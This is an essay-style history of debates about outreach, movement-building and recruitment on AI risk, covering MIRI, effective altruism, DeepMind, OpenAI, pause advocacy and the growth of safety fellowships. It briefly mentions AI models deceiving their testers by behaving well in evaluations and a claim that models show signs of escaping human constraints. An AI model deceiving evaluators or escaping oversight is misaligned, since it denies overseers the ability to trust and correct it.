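# Caution about public outreach and movement-building on AI risk

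## Reasons for holding back, 2013 to 2018

Some researchers and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and for more than a decade they have argued about how widely to spread that belief. Caution about outreach is the position that careless publicity can do more harm than silence. In the mid-2010s, most people working on the problem held some version of this position. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a later critique in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes a field that deliberately excluded the public for what seemed like good strategic reasons.

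*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early and admittedly shallow overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls it plausible that people will develop systems this century that can do many or even all cognitive tasks. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and it might pursue goals its makers never intended. Powerful actors might also react badly to the prospect of AGI, or use it badly once they have it, which Daniel Dewey calls strategic risk in *Potential risks from advanced AI*. People who take these possibilities seriously often class them as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

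Very few people did take them seriously. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that was among the first organisations devoted to the subject, held its first research workshop in November 2012 with four participants. MIRI (2013) reported in a strategy update that its second had twelve. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later called AI safety and governance "so incredibly neglected in 2017" in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*.

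Much of the existing support came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. EA was also small, with a membership that Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) put in the low thousands. In August 2015 its main conference held a discussion of AI whose speakers, according to the announcement *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI*, included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that his foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, would make the subject a major priority, partly because so few others were funding it. Because EA and work on AI risk shared so many people and so much money, people soon applied ideas about how EA should grow to the question of how to talk about AI.

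"Growing" can mean outreach, field-building or movement-building. Outreach is any effort to make people outside the field aware of the risk. Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people to work on it professionally. Hardly anyone objected to field-building, and Dewey thought it an uncertain strategy but liked that it gave funders something to measure. Movement-building, in the sense that later caused the most argument, means organising members of the public to put pressure on companies and governments. People used the term loosely at the time, and the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) used it to describe twelve years of gathering supporters and possible researchers through a conference and a web forum.

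### MIRI stops appealing to the public

MIRI, formerly called the Singularity Institute, used the newsletter to say that those twelve years were over, and that it had enough supporters and would now spend its money on research. In April 2013 MIRI gave two reasons for cutting public outreach: it was unclear that more outreach would achieve much, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing the same work with prestige that MIRI could not match. Neither reason is a claim that outreach does harm.

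A more worrying reason emerged at the end of the year, when MIRI's *2013 in Review* reported that its talks and networking had produced little. Staff had spoken about controlling superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere, to audiences of between 15 and 50, but only the talk to effective altruists had led to anything traceable, namely some donations. Networking events had produced "negligible value". The review attributed this partly to inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believe and the conclusion being argued for, and partly to the audience. In MIRI's early years, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had appealed directly to people about superintelligence, but he had mostly reached people who liked future technology, and their replies to his arguments resembled free association. So he wrote about how to reason well instead,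 first in a long series of blog posts and then in a Harry Potter fan novel. MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the novel's opening chapters, and by 2013 the novel was the most common first contact among newcomers who went on to donate or do research.

This evidence is informal. The reviewer asked people who had already turned up how they got there, and warned that better data might overturn the conclusions. Still, it suggests that a small research group was wasting its time on general audiences. *2013 in Review* has no data on whether those audiences came away with a worse opinion of the subject.

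### Awareness and inclination

Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, used a model to argue that outreach could do harm. The model places each person on a plane according to their awareness, which is how much they know about a movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they regard it or would if they knew more. As people hear about the movement, their awareness rises and their inclination may shift up or down. Those who come to know a lot about it join if they like it and become opponents if they don't. Opponents turn newcomers against the movement and get in the way of policy. Cotton-Barratt thought that a small group with no opposition might shift policy more easily than a large one with vocal enemies.

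He then compared two kinds of effort. Publicity raises awareness, and his example is a stunt that gets wide press coverage. Advocacy reaches fewer people but leaves them better disposed, as a persuasive newspaper article might. Which is better depends on where the movement will end up, and he saw four possibilities:

- **Saturation:** enough people join to do all the useful work, and growth stops.
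- **Collapse:** opinion turns against the movement, or enthusiasm drains away, and it shrinks.
- **Controversy:** nearly everyone has heard of it, some support it and many do not, as with abortion.
- **Acceptance:** support becomes normal, as it did for taking lead out of consumer products.

Under saturation or acceptance, the movement's final size is more or less fixed, so outreach can only help the movement reach it sooner, and publicity usually does that faster. Publicity is also better if people's inclination toward the movement is very hard to change, or if early work matters much more than late work. Advocacy is better if the final size depends on how people see the movement, if people take their opinions from those around them, or if the work will need political consensus. Cotton-Barratt expected EA to end in controversy, where small changes in attitude can matter a great deal. For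 example, if attitudes among a billion people follow a bell curve and only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average ever join, the movement will have 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 would add another 35,000.

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people is growing by 10 a day and heading for one million. A stunt would bring in 300 people at once but permanently put off 1% of everyone who might have joined. Today 1% of the movement is 100 people, so the stunt looks worthwhile.

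In the long run, however, the movement loses more than twice as much work as it gains. Three hundred recruits are a month's growth, so all later growth happens a month earlier. That adds a month's work from each of the 990,000 people who have yet to join, or 82,500 person-years. But the movement also levels off 10,000 people short of its million, which loses 200,000 person-years over twenty years at that level.

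Cotton-Barratt stopped at twenty years and did not give a break-even point, but one can be calculated from his numbers. Dividing 82,500 by 10,000 gives 8.25, so the loss overtakes the gain about eight years after the movement reaches full size, or somewhat sooner if supporters lost during its growth are counted. Full size may be far off, since he thought EA might take twenty to fifty years to reach millions of people. On these numbers, someone who expected AGI within ten years should accept the stunt for its 300 recruits, because the losses would not have time to outweigh the gain.

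It also depends on the 1% staying put off. Cotton-Barratt listed how quickly attitudes fade as an open question, and he estimated in a rough spreadsheet that fading would cut the value of changing someone's opinion by a factor of four. Even so, he valued a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion of EA at about $150,000 of future work, compared with $300,000 for a new member. He said that such figures were "basically pulled out of my head", though he would have been mildly surprised if they were off by much more than a factor of ten.

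His practical advice was to avoid hostility and moralising, to stay off controversial topics and generally to conform to social norms. The worry about looking strange was reasonable, because people who look odd give strangers a second reason to dismiss the claim that machines may end humanity. In *Two different events, two different perspectives on artificial intelligence risks*, a visitor to EA's 2017 San Francisco conference described feeling overdressed in a sports coat made of sweatshirt fabric and noted a "disturbingly high number" of people drinking Coke and Sprite.

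Cotton-Barratt also argued that a shortage of credible work was holding back interest in existential risk, whereas charities working on global poverty could show proven results. He therefore considered research that visibly helped to be among the best publicity available. By 2017 he had also come to think that the ideal community for some problems might be quite small. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* later settled on a compromise in which the centre would mostly inform people who were already well inclined, because inclination is harder to change than awareness. In practice, this is close to field-building and leaves out the general public.

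### Fidelity

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, had by then adopted a second argument for caution. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Kerry Vaughan (2017) compared the spread of effective altruism to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. Fidelity is how much of an idea's detail and nuance survives as it spreads. Vaughan judged a channel by its breadth (how many ideas it can carry), depth (how much nuance it allows), environment (whether people there are open to changing their minds) and feedback (whether the speaker can correct the message over time). A long private conversation does well on all four, while a political argument on Twitter fails on all of them.

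Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. The full argument has many qualifications, including ones about who would otherwise take the job and what the person is best suited to. Its proponents had set these out in a philosophy paper and a hundred-page thesis, but when they later gave interviews, the headlines were ones such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan feared that coverage like this raised awareness without raising inclination, which is a bad outcome in Cotton-Barratt's model. So CEA turned away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts, academic work and meetings in person.

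The harm from a garbled message depends on what people do with it. A reader who misunderstands earning to give may donate to the wrong charity or think bankers are being treated too leniently. But a reader who learns only that AGI will be immensely powerful might decide to build it first, which people have long feared.

Some people who accepted the model thought the movement had taken it too far by treating it as a reason to stay off social media. They granted that social media is a poor place for nuance, but argued that the conversation goes on there regardless. If nobody who understands the ideas takes part, newcomers learn them from opponents or half-informed friends. That seems right, and it exposes a gap in the model, which ranks channels but doesn't account for what people will hear on a channel once the careful people leave.

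Arepo (2022) argued in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that after five years the policy still rested on a few anecdotes, and that nobody had publicly weighed its costs. A small number of people doing exactly what EA recommends might achieve less than a large number doing roughly that. Peter Singer's philosophical argument about animals had changed into an animal-rights movement and been diluted into part-time vegetarianism, and Arepo thought both had been good for animals. Arepo also argued that keeping supporters away from reporters left the coverage to detractors. For example, when an *Economist* journalist asked to visit a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool, its organisers turned him away at the door, and the resulting article ended with a neighbour complaining about the noise.

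Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended the policy in the comments on Arepo's post. He said that almost everyone he knew who had given such interviews regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words. Others described interviews that went well, and Habryka conceded that he had perhaps heard more about the bad ones. Another commenter suggested, half joking, that people should flip a coin before each interview and compare the articles. Nobody in the exchange produced such a comparison, so the fidelity model, on which the policy was based, remained a plausible hunch.

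### Groff asks about a grassroots movement

Neither model was specific to AI. Two blog posts from August 2017 document the AI-specific reasons well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, had just released an open letter to a United Nations conference about lethal autonomous weapons. In *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?*, Zach Groff (2017) doubted that governments would act on expert letters alone and asked whether public pressure might help.

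A commenter gave Groff three reasons against a mass movement for safe AGI. The first was that a campaign could set AI researchers against the people worried about safety. Groff didn't believe that annoying some researchers would outweigh the benefit of public and official pressure. The second was that the problem is harder to explain than most causes. He replied that a message that is hard to convey may call for more outreach. The third was that the field was so young that research could still clear up a great deal of uncertainty. He found this plausible and allowed that the movement might have to wait.

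A week or so later he collected the answers in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. He reported that the predominant view among people working on AI safety was that only research was useful for now, and that even outreach to elites should wait. They argued that nobody knew how to make AGI safe, so there was no policy to ask for, and that regulation might constrain ethical developers and leave the technology to bad actors. They also thought the problem lay almost entirely in the future, and compared working on it in 2017 to working on climate change in 1900.

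Some of these reasons would last longer than others. There was no policy to ask for in 2017, but that reason would lapse once somebody worked out a request worth making. The comparison with 1900 held only as long as AGI was far away. *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) judged that most machine-learning researchers thought AGI was too far away for useful work to begin. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told the BBC that it was much too early to think about regulation. The youth of the field and the shortage of credible research that had concerned Cotton-Barratt were temporary by nature.

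The objection to regulation is more durable. Rules may bind only the careful if their reach is limited or others can escape them, and this is as much a problem for a late law as for an early one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related worry from the researcher Seth Baum, that rules imposed from outside may backfire because AI researchers will look for ways around them. Baum preferred measures that make researchers want to build safe systems, such as conferences and professional norms, and advised treating them as good people whose jobs were not under threat. These measures are also a form of outreach, aimed at a few thousand specialists and designed to avoid annoying them.

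Groff still had doubts. He could already name some things to ask for, such as coordination among the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons short of a ban, and he thought institutions set up for those might prove useful later. He thought confrontational outreach would polarise people, but careful and friendly outreach need not. The benefits of outreach could also outweigh the harm from some bad explanations along the way. He accepted that campaigning about superintelligence might not help in 2017, but wondered whether somebody should be preparing for when it was near.

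## Whether warnings about AI led people to build it, 2010 to 2026

Most objections to outreach in 2017 were that it would waste effort or make a bad impression. A more serious objection is that warnings speed up the work they warn about. Anyone who says AI could end humanity is also saying it will be extremely powerful, which leads some listeners to conclude that nobody should build it and others that they had better build it first. The second group may be small, but one billionaire or government in it can affect AI development more than thousands of worried readers.

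A warning about AI helps if the listeners who turn cautious do more good in total than the listeners who join the race do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people hear a warning. A hundred turn cautious and do one unit of good each, and one founds a company that does 200 units of harm. The warning has then done 100 units more harm than good. But if there was a 70% chance that somebody would have founded an equivalent company anyway, the expected harm from the warning is only 60 units, which is 40 less than the good. The same discount applies to the good done by cautious people who would have started worrying anyway. Much of the dispute is therefore about what would have happened without the warnings.

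### Early doubts about mentioning a race

The philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might try to prevent superhuman AI from being built because of the danger. They agreed that it would not, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first. Brian Tomasik quoted this exchange in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), after a friend suggested that talking about an AI arms race might start one early.

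Tomasik was worried enough to consider promoting international cooperation without explaining why. But his gut feeling was that open discussion was not too risky. Films had already made superhuman AI famous, and governments cannot design inspections for a technology they know nothing about. Governments that considered the problem decades ahead would also see that they had time to negotiate, and would be less likely to panic. This applies only to early warnings, because a government that first takes notice when AGI looks close does not have that time. If warnings can set off races, this is a reason to give them sooner, but most people in the field in 2017 wanted to wait.

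Around 2017, a LessWrong user listed three options: tell no one and work in secret, tell people who are close to working on AGI, or tell everyone. Telling everyone might reach researchers whom a private approach would miss, but it might also attract governments, which did not yet have large teams "hoovering up all the talent". Another user wondered whether AI risk should stay a laughing stock until researchers had solved the technical problem.

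Others disagreed. One replied that far more people already cared about AI than about its risks, so a warning would add little to interest in AI. Another asked why awareness among leaders should lead to an arms race rather than cooperation. In response, someone pointed out that atomic scientists had failed to prevent the nuclear arms race, though both sides admitted that this was only one example. A third doubted that LessWrong could change public opinion at all. Telling only people close to AGI had problems too, since an AI researcher in the discussion had read the arguments, found them unconvincing and wanted to see working code. But by then, some people close to AGI had been hearing the arguments for years.

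### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted money to build AGI, but few investors were interested. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute used to gather supporters. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* archive lists talks there by both Legg and Yudkowsky. According to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) also describes Yudkowsky introducing them to Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, which made him DeepMind's first major investor.

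There is less evidence that Yudkowsky gave the founders the idea. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he formed his view of AGI in about 2001, after *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and TIME reports that he took this seriously enough to return to university in 2003 for a doctorate. Legg also worried about safety, but he seems to have decided to work on AGI because he thought it was feasible.

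In about 2012, Hassabis gave a warning of his own over lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would let humanity escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk had not thought of that, and the warning soon led him to invest in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

### OpenAI

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that a machine much smarter than people could escape their control. Musk read it, and so did Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. The book may have strengthened Musk's fears, but Hassabis had alarmed him about two years earlier.

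In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which come largely from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He also advised holding back a letter calling for regulation until the project was under way. Musk agreed to his outline in June, and they founded OpenAI that December.

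The founders knew the arguments for caution. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research, as OpenAI planned to do, might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, answered that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, and that OpenAI could become less open as AGI got closer. In 2018 Greg Brockman, also a founder, wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. They went ahead anyway because they thought someone was bound to build AGI and they distrusted DeepMind, the company in the lead. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

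Musk gave a simpler explanation when he testified in 2026. He said OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI, as quoted in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. But Metz and colleagues place that quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, a month after he had agreed to Altman's outline. Unless Page had used the word before, the insult can only have strengthened an existing plan. The emails are more consistent with evidence filed before the trial and described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which says Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Musk also testified that AI had to be kept away from anyone trying to profit from it, and later acknowledged, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*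 (2026), that his own AI company is for-profit.

In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The claim about DeepMind agrees with the other evidence. Altman was involved in starting OpenAI and should know what influenced the decision, but he was also teasing Yudkowsky, who thought the company might kill everyone. The 2015 emails are about Google and DeepMind and do not mention Yudkowsky.

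### What would have happened anyway

Nothing in these records can show when work on AGI would have begun without the warnings, or how careful it would have been.

There are some reasons to think the effort to build AGI would have begun later without the warnings. AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to Altman about it, as he recalled in an interview that Fortune (2025) quotes. A single introduction or investor matters more in a field like that. henryaj adds in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that effective altruists later supplied some of the key techniques. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent a way to train language models on human feedback, which turned the models into useful assistants. Amodei also pushed OpenAI to train a far larger model when many of its researchers doubted that it would work. henryaj concedes that all this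 might have happened without effective altruists.

Amodei and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, intending to develop AI under tight controls. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, OpenAI then rushed out ChatGPT in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. People worried about AI had helped found both companies.

But plenty of money also went into AI for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built a neural network that was surprisingly good at recognising common objects. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid for their services, and Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million. The bidders didn't need warnings that AI might end the world to become interested. Legg thinks DeepMind may have sped up progress a bit, but that much of it would have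 come soon anyway, because several researchers often have the same idea at once. He has an obvious interest in believing this. Mallaby also leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, while the LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced.

It is even harder to say whether other founders would have been less careful. When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they turned down a bigger payout from Facebook because Facebook would not agree to rule out military use and accept independent oversight. Founders who had never worried about AI would probably have taken the money. But the oversight board first met in August 2015, at SpaceX with Musk present, and within months Musk had helped start a competitor. Hassabis was furious, because he had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project.

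On balance, fear of AI probably led people to found the first AGI companies somewhat sooner and made those companies more careful than they would otherwise have been. It probably also gave DeepMind a rival sooner, and competition made it harder for the companies to be careful.

### Caution and competition

In early 2023, Holden Karnofsky gave the most detailed account of why warnings about AI lead people to build it. He distinguishes a caution frame, in which the main danger is that a race to build powerful AI turns out badly for everyone, from a competition frame, in which what matters most is whether the right people build it first.

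He imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it hastily could be disastrous. The friend has to accept the first claim before the second makes sense, and the first is easier to grasp. So the friend may accept only the first, and rush to help people they like build AI as fast as possible.

Karnofsky said he had seen this happen several times, though he felt unable to give examples. He worried most about governments, especially their national-security staff, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries and less used to dangers that threaten all countries at once. He did not agree that past warnings had done more harm than good, and he still wanted people to spread the word. But he advised against telling people only that AI is important, imminent or dangerous. He preferred messages that give people a reason to hold back:

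- AI could turn against the people who build it, whoever they are.
- An AI could behave well in tests because it is deceiving its testers, so reassuring results may mean little.
- Developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it.
- Research on making AI safe is admirable work.
- AI companies may need to act in unusual ways, for example by putting safety ahead of profit.
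- The world is not ready for what is coming.

He also wanted listeners to understand these points well enough to defend them in a detailed argument, and thought long-term relationships would achieve this better than viral posts. His reasoning matches the fidelity model, but he explained more clearly what goes wrong when half the message gets lost.

The history of OpenAI suggests that understanding the danger of AI is not enough to keep people from building it. Its founders had accepted that AI could destroy its own makers, the message Karnofsky most wanted to spread. They competed because they also believed that nobody could stop AI, so the only choice left was who would build it. To change the minds of people who believe this, a warning would also have to persuade them that it is possible to get rivals to stop.

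### Whether calls for a pause backfire

Campaigners such as Holly Elmore later began asking the public to support a pause in AI development, which raised the question of whether warnings would lead governments to build it too. One supporter of a pause argued on the EA Forum that the early warnings had been worth giving because they had produced at least a small field of serious safety researchers. Warning politicians seemed more dangerous to this writer, because some governments would decide not to build powerful AI but others would decide to build it first, and governments can do more harm than a startup. The writer put the odds that pause advocacy was doing net harm at about 50%.

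A commenter replied that it was too late to avoid drawing attention to AI, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had enough money and talent to end the world. The commenter added that governments that started building AI might even slow progress by splitting the available researchers and hardware, and that the chance of a treaty was worth the risk. The writer answered that AI could still attract more attention and that a treaty would probably gain only a few years, so extra attention could still lose more time than it gained.

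The writer is right that a race can always get faster. But companies that already know what AI is worth will learn little from a protest, so the remaining danger lies mostly with governments that have not yet committed. How a campaign affects those governments depends heavily on what the campaigners ask for. Officials can at least learn from a call for a treaty that there is an alternative to racing, which they would not learn from a warning alone.

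Matthew Barnett argued in late 2023 that advocates were overrating their influence. Within a year, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit and Congress was discussing legislation, though many people worried about AI had assumed that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. Based on the timing, Barnett thought the main cause was progress in language models, more than any special push by effective altruists. He expected substantial regulation regardless, and wanted people to work on making it sensible instead of campaigning for it in general.

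If he was right, the discount in the opening comparison applies to both sides, so campaigners deserve less of the credit for public caution and less of the blame for governments racing to build AI. But his evidence is not entirely independent of advocacy, because it includes an open letter calling for a pause and a statement about extinction signed by prominent scientists, both organised by people who wanted to raise the alarm. ChatGPT may have made officials pay attention, but it did not determine which arguments they heard. Their attention also did not lead steadily to regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety at a summit in Paris the next month.

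### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

A single proposal can call for both caution and American leadership. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis proposed a body that would test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to pass the tests before selling in the American market. He modelled the body on the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government supervision, and wanted it running within months.

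henryaj called the plan "much too little, much too late" and would prefer several countries to agree to slow or pause the most advanced work. Without such an agreement, henryaj would rather see America ahead than China, even though American efforts to stay ahead may have set off the race.

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The cadets at West Point had assumed that a foreign power would continue if America held back. The essay cannot prove them wrong, but it shows that a leading party journal has taken up the idea that AI could endanger everyone, including China.

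Nuclear treaties are a mixed precedent. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms-control agreement had held back a technology that the United States wanted and could develop. Greenwood later thought a treaty on intermediate-range missiles was more significant, but it restricted one use of a known technology, whereas a pause in AI would have to stop development of the technology itself.

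## The case for recruiting faster and speaking to the public, from 2022

By one count, about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022. Anyone who expected AGI within a decade or two had reason to want many more, but some people in the field thought growing it quickly would do harm. After ChatGPT made AI famous at the end of that year, a similar argument began about whether to address the public.

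### Who should work on AI safety

Cotton-Barratt had given a general reason for staying small in 2017, in a foreword to the essay with his model of awareness and inclination. A larger movement spends more effort on communication and coordination, and each extra person working on a problem tends to add less than the one before, so doubling a movement may produce much less than double the value. People also differ greatly in what they can contribute to a given problem. The best community might include as many as possible of the people who are very well placed to help, and few others, because the others would make it harder for the core group to work together.

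AI safety also had its own worries about recruiting. A beginner needs supervision from someone who could otherwise be doing research. Weak recruits may lower the field's standards for judging its work. A recruit who learns how advanced models work can take that knowledge to a team making them more powerful. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd recalls that an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd helps run MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

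In 2022 Peter Park, a behavioural scientist, proposed recruiting capabilities researchers, the people who make AI more powerful, until most AI research in the world was about safety. Advocates would talk to them one at a time and learn which arguments worked, and each convert would mentor further converts. Park also wanted to make safety research more prestigious than capabilities research, so that a job building powerful AI would become like a job at an oil company, well paid but not much admired.

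A commenter told him not to go ahead. More than 10,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019, and talking to everyone in the field, including engineers, would take hundreds of thousands of hours at least. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without changing their minds. An organised effort to convert the rest might strike them as weird or even unethical, and it might give reckless people the idea of racing to build AGI.

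The commenter also doubted that capabilities researchers were the right people to recruit. Suppose that each doubling of the effort put into a field produces the same amount of progress, and that 300 people work on safety and 30,000 on capabilities (these numbers are invented). Moving 300 people from capabilities to safety would double the effort on safety but cut the effort on capabilities by only 1%, or about a seventieth of a doubling. Nearly all the benefit would come from having more safety researchers, so the field should recruit whoever would contribute most to safety research, and that might be students.

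A supporter of Park's plan replied that fewer than 1,000 people were really responsible for progress towards AGI. Taking 300 people out of 1,000 would undo about half a doubling, so slowing down capabilities would be worth about half as much as strengthening safety. The commenter agreed that a smaller target made the plan more feasible, but still doubted that arguments could persuade people to leave when they had such good reasons to stay.

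### What happened as the field grew

The field did grow, and by 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. This leaves out many researchers at universities and elsewhere, but the total is small even with them included. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

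Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. The number of researchers MATS puts to work has been growing by 25% a year, a rate that would increase it about sixfold over the same period. He says the leading AI companies have doubled or tripled in size every year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

Plenty of people want to join the field. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer of 2026, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Mentors ranked another 63 applicants who were placed on the waiting list. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked in the field the year before. It is also easy to find more applicants. In *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, a former Google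 employee reports appealing to laid-off technology workers in May 2026 and speaking to 27 of them by phone within a day, though it is too early to tell whether any will do useful work.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described organisations that had money to hire but too few senior researchers to supervise juniors. These organisations hire only people who can work almost alone, and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. AI is making this worse, because senior engineers get more out of AI tools. They notice when the generated code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

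The cautious side was right that mentors' time would run short, but the field protected that time by turning nearly everyone away. Kidd thinks the field should do this, attracting many people and keeping standards high at the later stages. A commenter with long experience of judging grant applications objected that people who feel unfairly excluded stay and either learn to look like what the selectors want or press the field to lower its standards, as has happened at elite universities.

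MATS is a partial test of this. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd reports that mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test have gone up. The critic thought the typical fellow had got worse, and claimed that half of recent fellows could hardly explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this did not match his experience. The critic also pointed out that a falling acceptance rate proves little, since it would also fall if more people were gaming the process.

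Kidd and the critic are partly talking about different things. Kidd agrees that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier, and he thinks this is good. The critic wants people who can tell which experiments matter. Growth seems to have changed the kind of person who enters the field, and whether this has diluted the field depends on which kind of person it needs more.

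The fear that recruits would go on to build more powerful AI is harder to check. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered a survey, a little under half of those asked. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend, and that one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS later listed three alumni under capabilities, two of whom described work at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. More recently, MATS reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work on alignment, transparency or security.

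These numbers suggest that few recruits openly switch sides. But they don't settle the matter, because the critic also considers much of the safety work inside AI companies harmful, arguing that it pressures researchers to understate the danger. In a 2025 survey by MATS, at least half of the respondents from every cohort counted as working at a leading AI company and at least 83% as working at an AI safety organisation. The two categories overlap too much to separate the people who make AI safer from those who help sell it, and it may not be possible to separate them.

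On balance, the case for recruiting more juniors looks weaker than it did in 2022, and the case for recruiting senior people looks stronger. Park's plan was far too ambitious, but an experienced AI researcher who changes fields can supervise others, which a promising student can't do. Managers and organisers are also scarce. Openings for them can attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none have what the organisation is looking for.

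### The turn to the public in 2023

Before ChatGPT existed, some people already wanted to prepare the public for AI risk. In a 2022 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, one entrant argued that it would be a mistake to wait for a finished list of policies before speaking to the public. By then, the entrant reasoned, people might be enjoying AI products every day, and it is harder to change someone's opinion than to help them form one. The entrant proposed testing messages in focus groups and expanding slowly.

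In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and reporters suddenly became interested. Within days a writer on the EA Forum urged people who knew about AI risk to accept nearly every interview, because even the biggest stories last about a week. The writer thought minor technical errors mattered little, because the public knew almost nothing about the subject and would remember only that AI might kill everyone, while officials who wanted details would go to experts.

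This is close to the reverse of the fidelity model. The writer relied partly on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. Repetition may well work, but it works for false claims too, so the companies could use it just as easily. The writer also guessed, without any data, that fewer than a quarter of articles would be hostile and that fewer than a quarter of readers would react badly to the rest.

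One commenter objected that publicity could speed up the race to build AGI, as earlier warnings had. The writer answered that this time was different because a journalist had just asked about AI risk at a White House briefing.

### Crying wolf

A few months later Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, worried that the outreach had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. But the public was hearing very urgent warnings about it, and politicians were staking their reputations on it.

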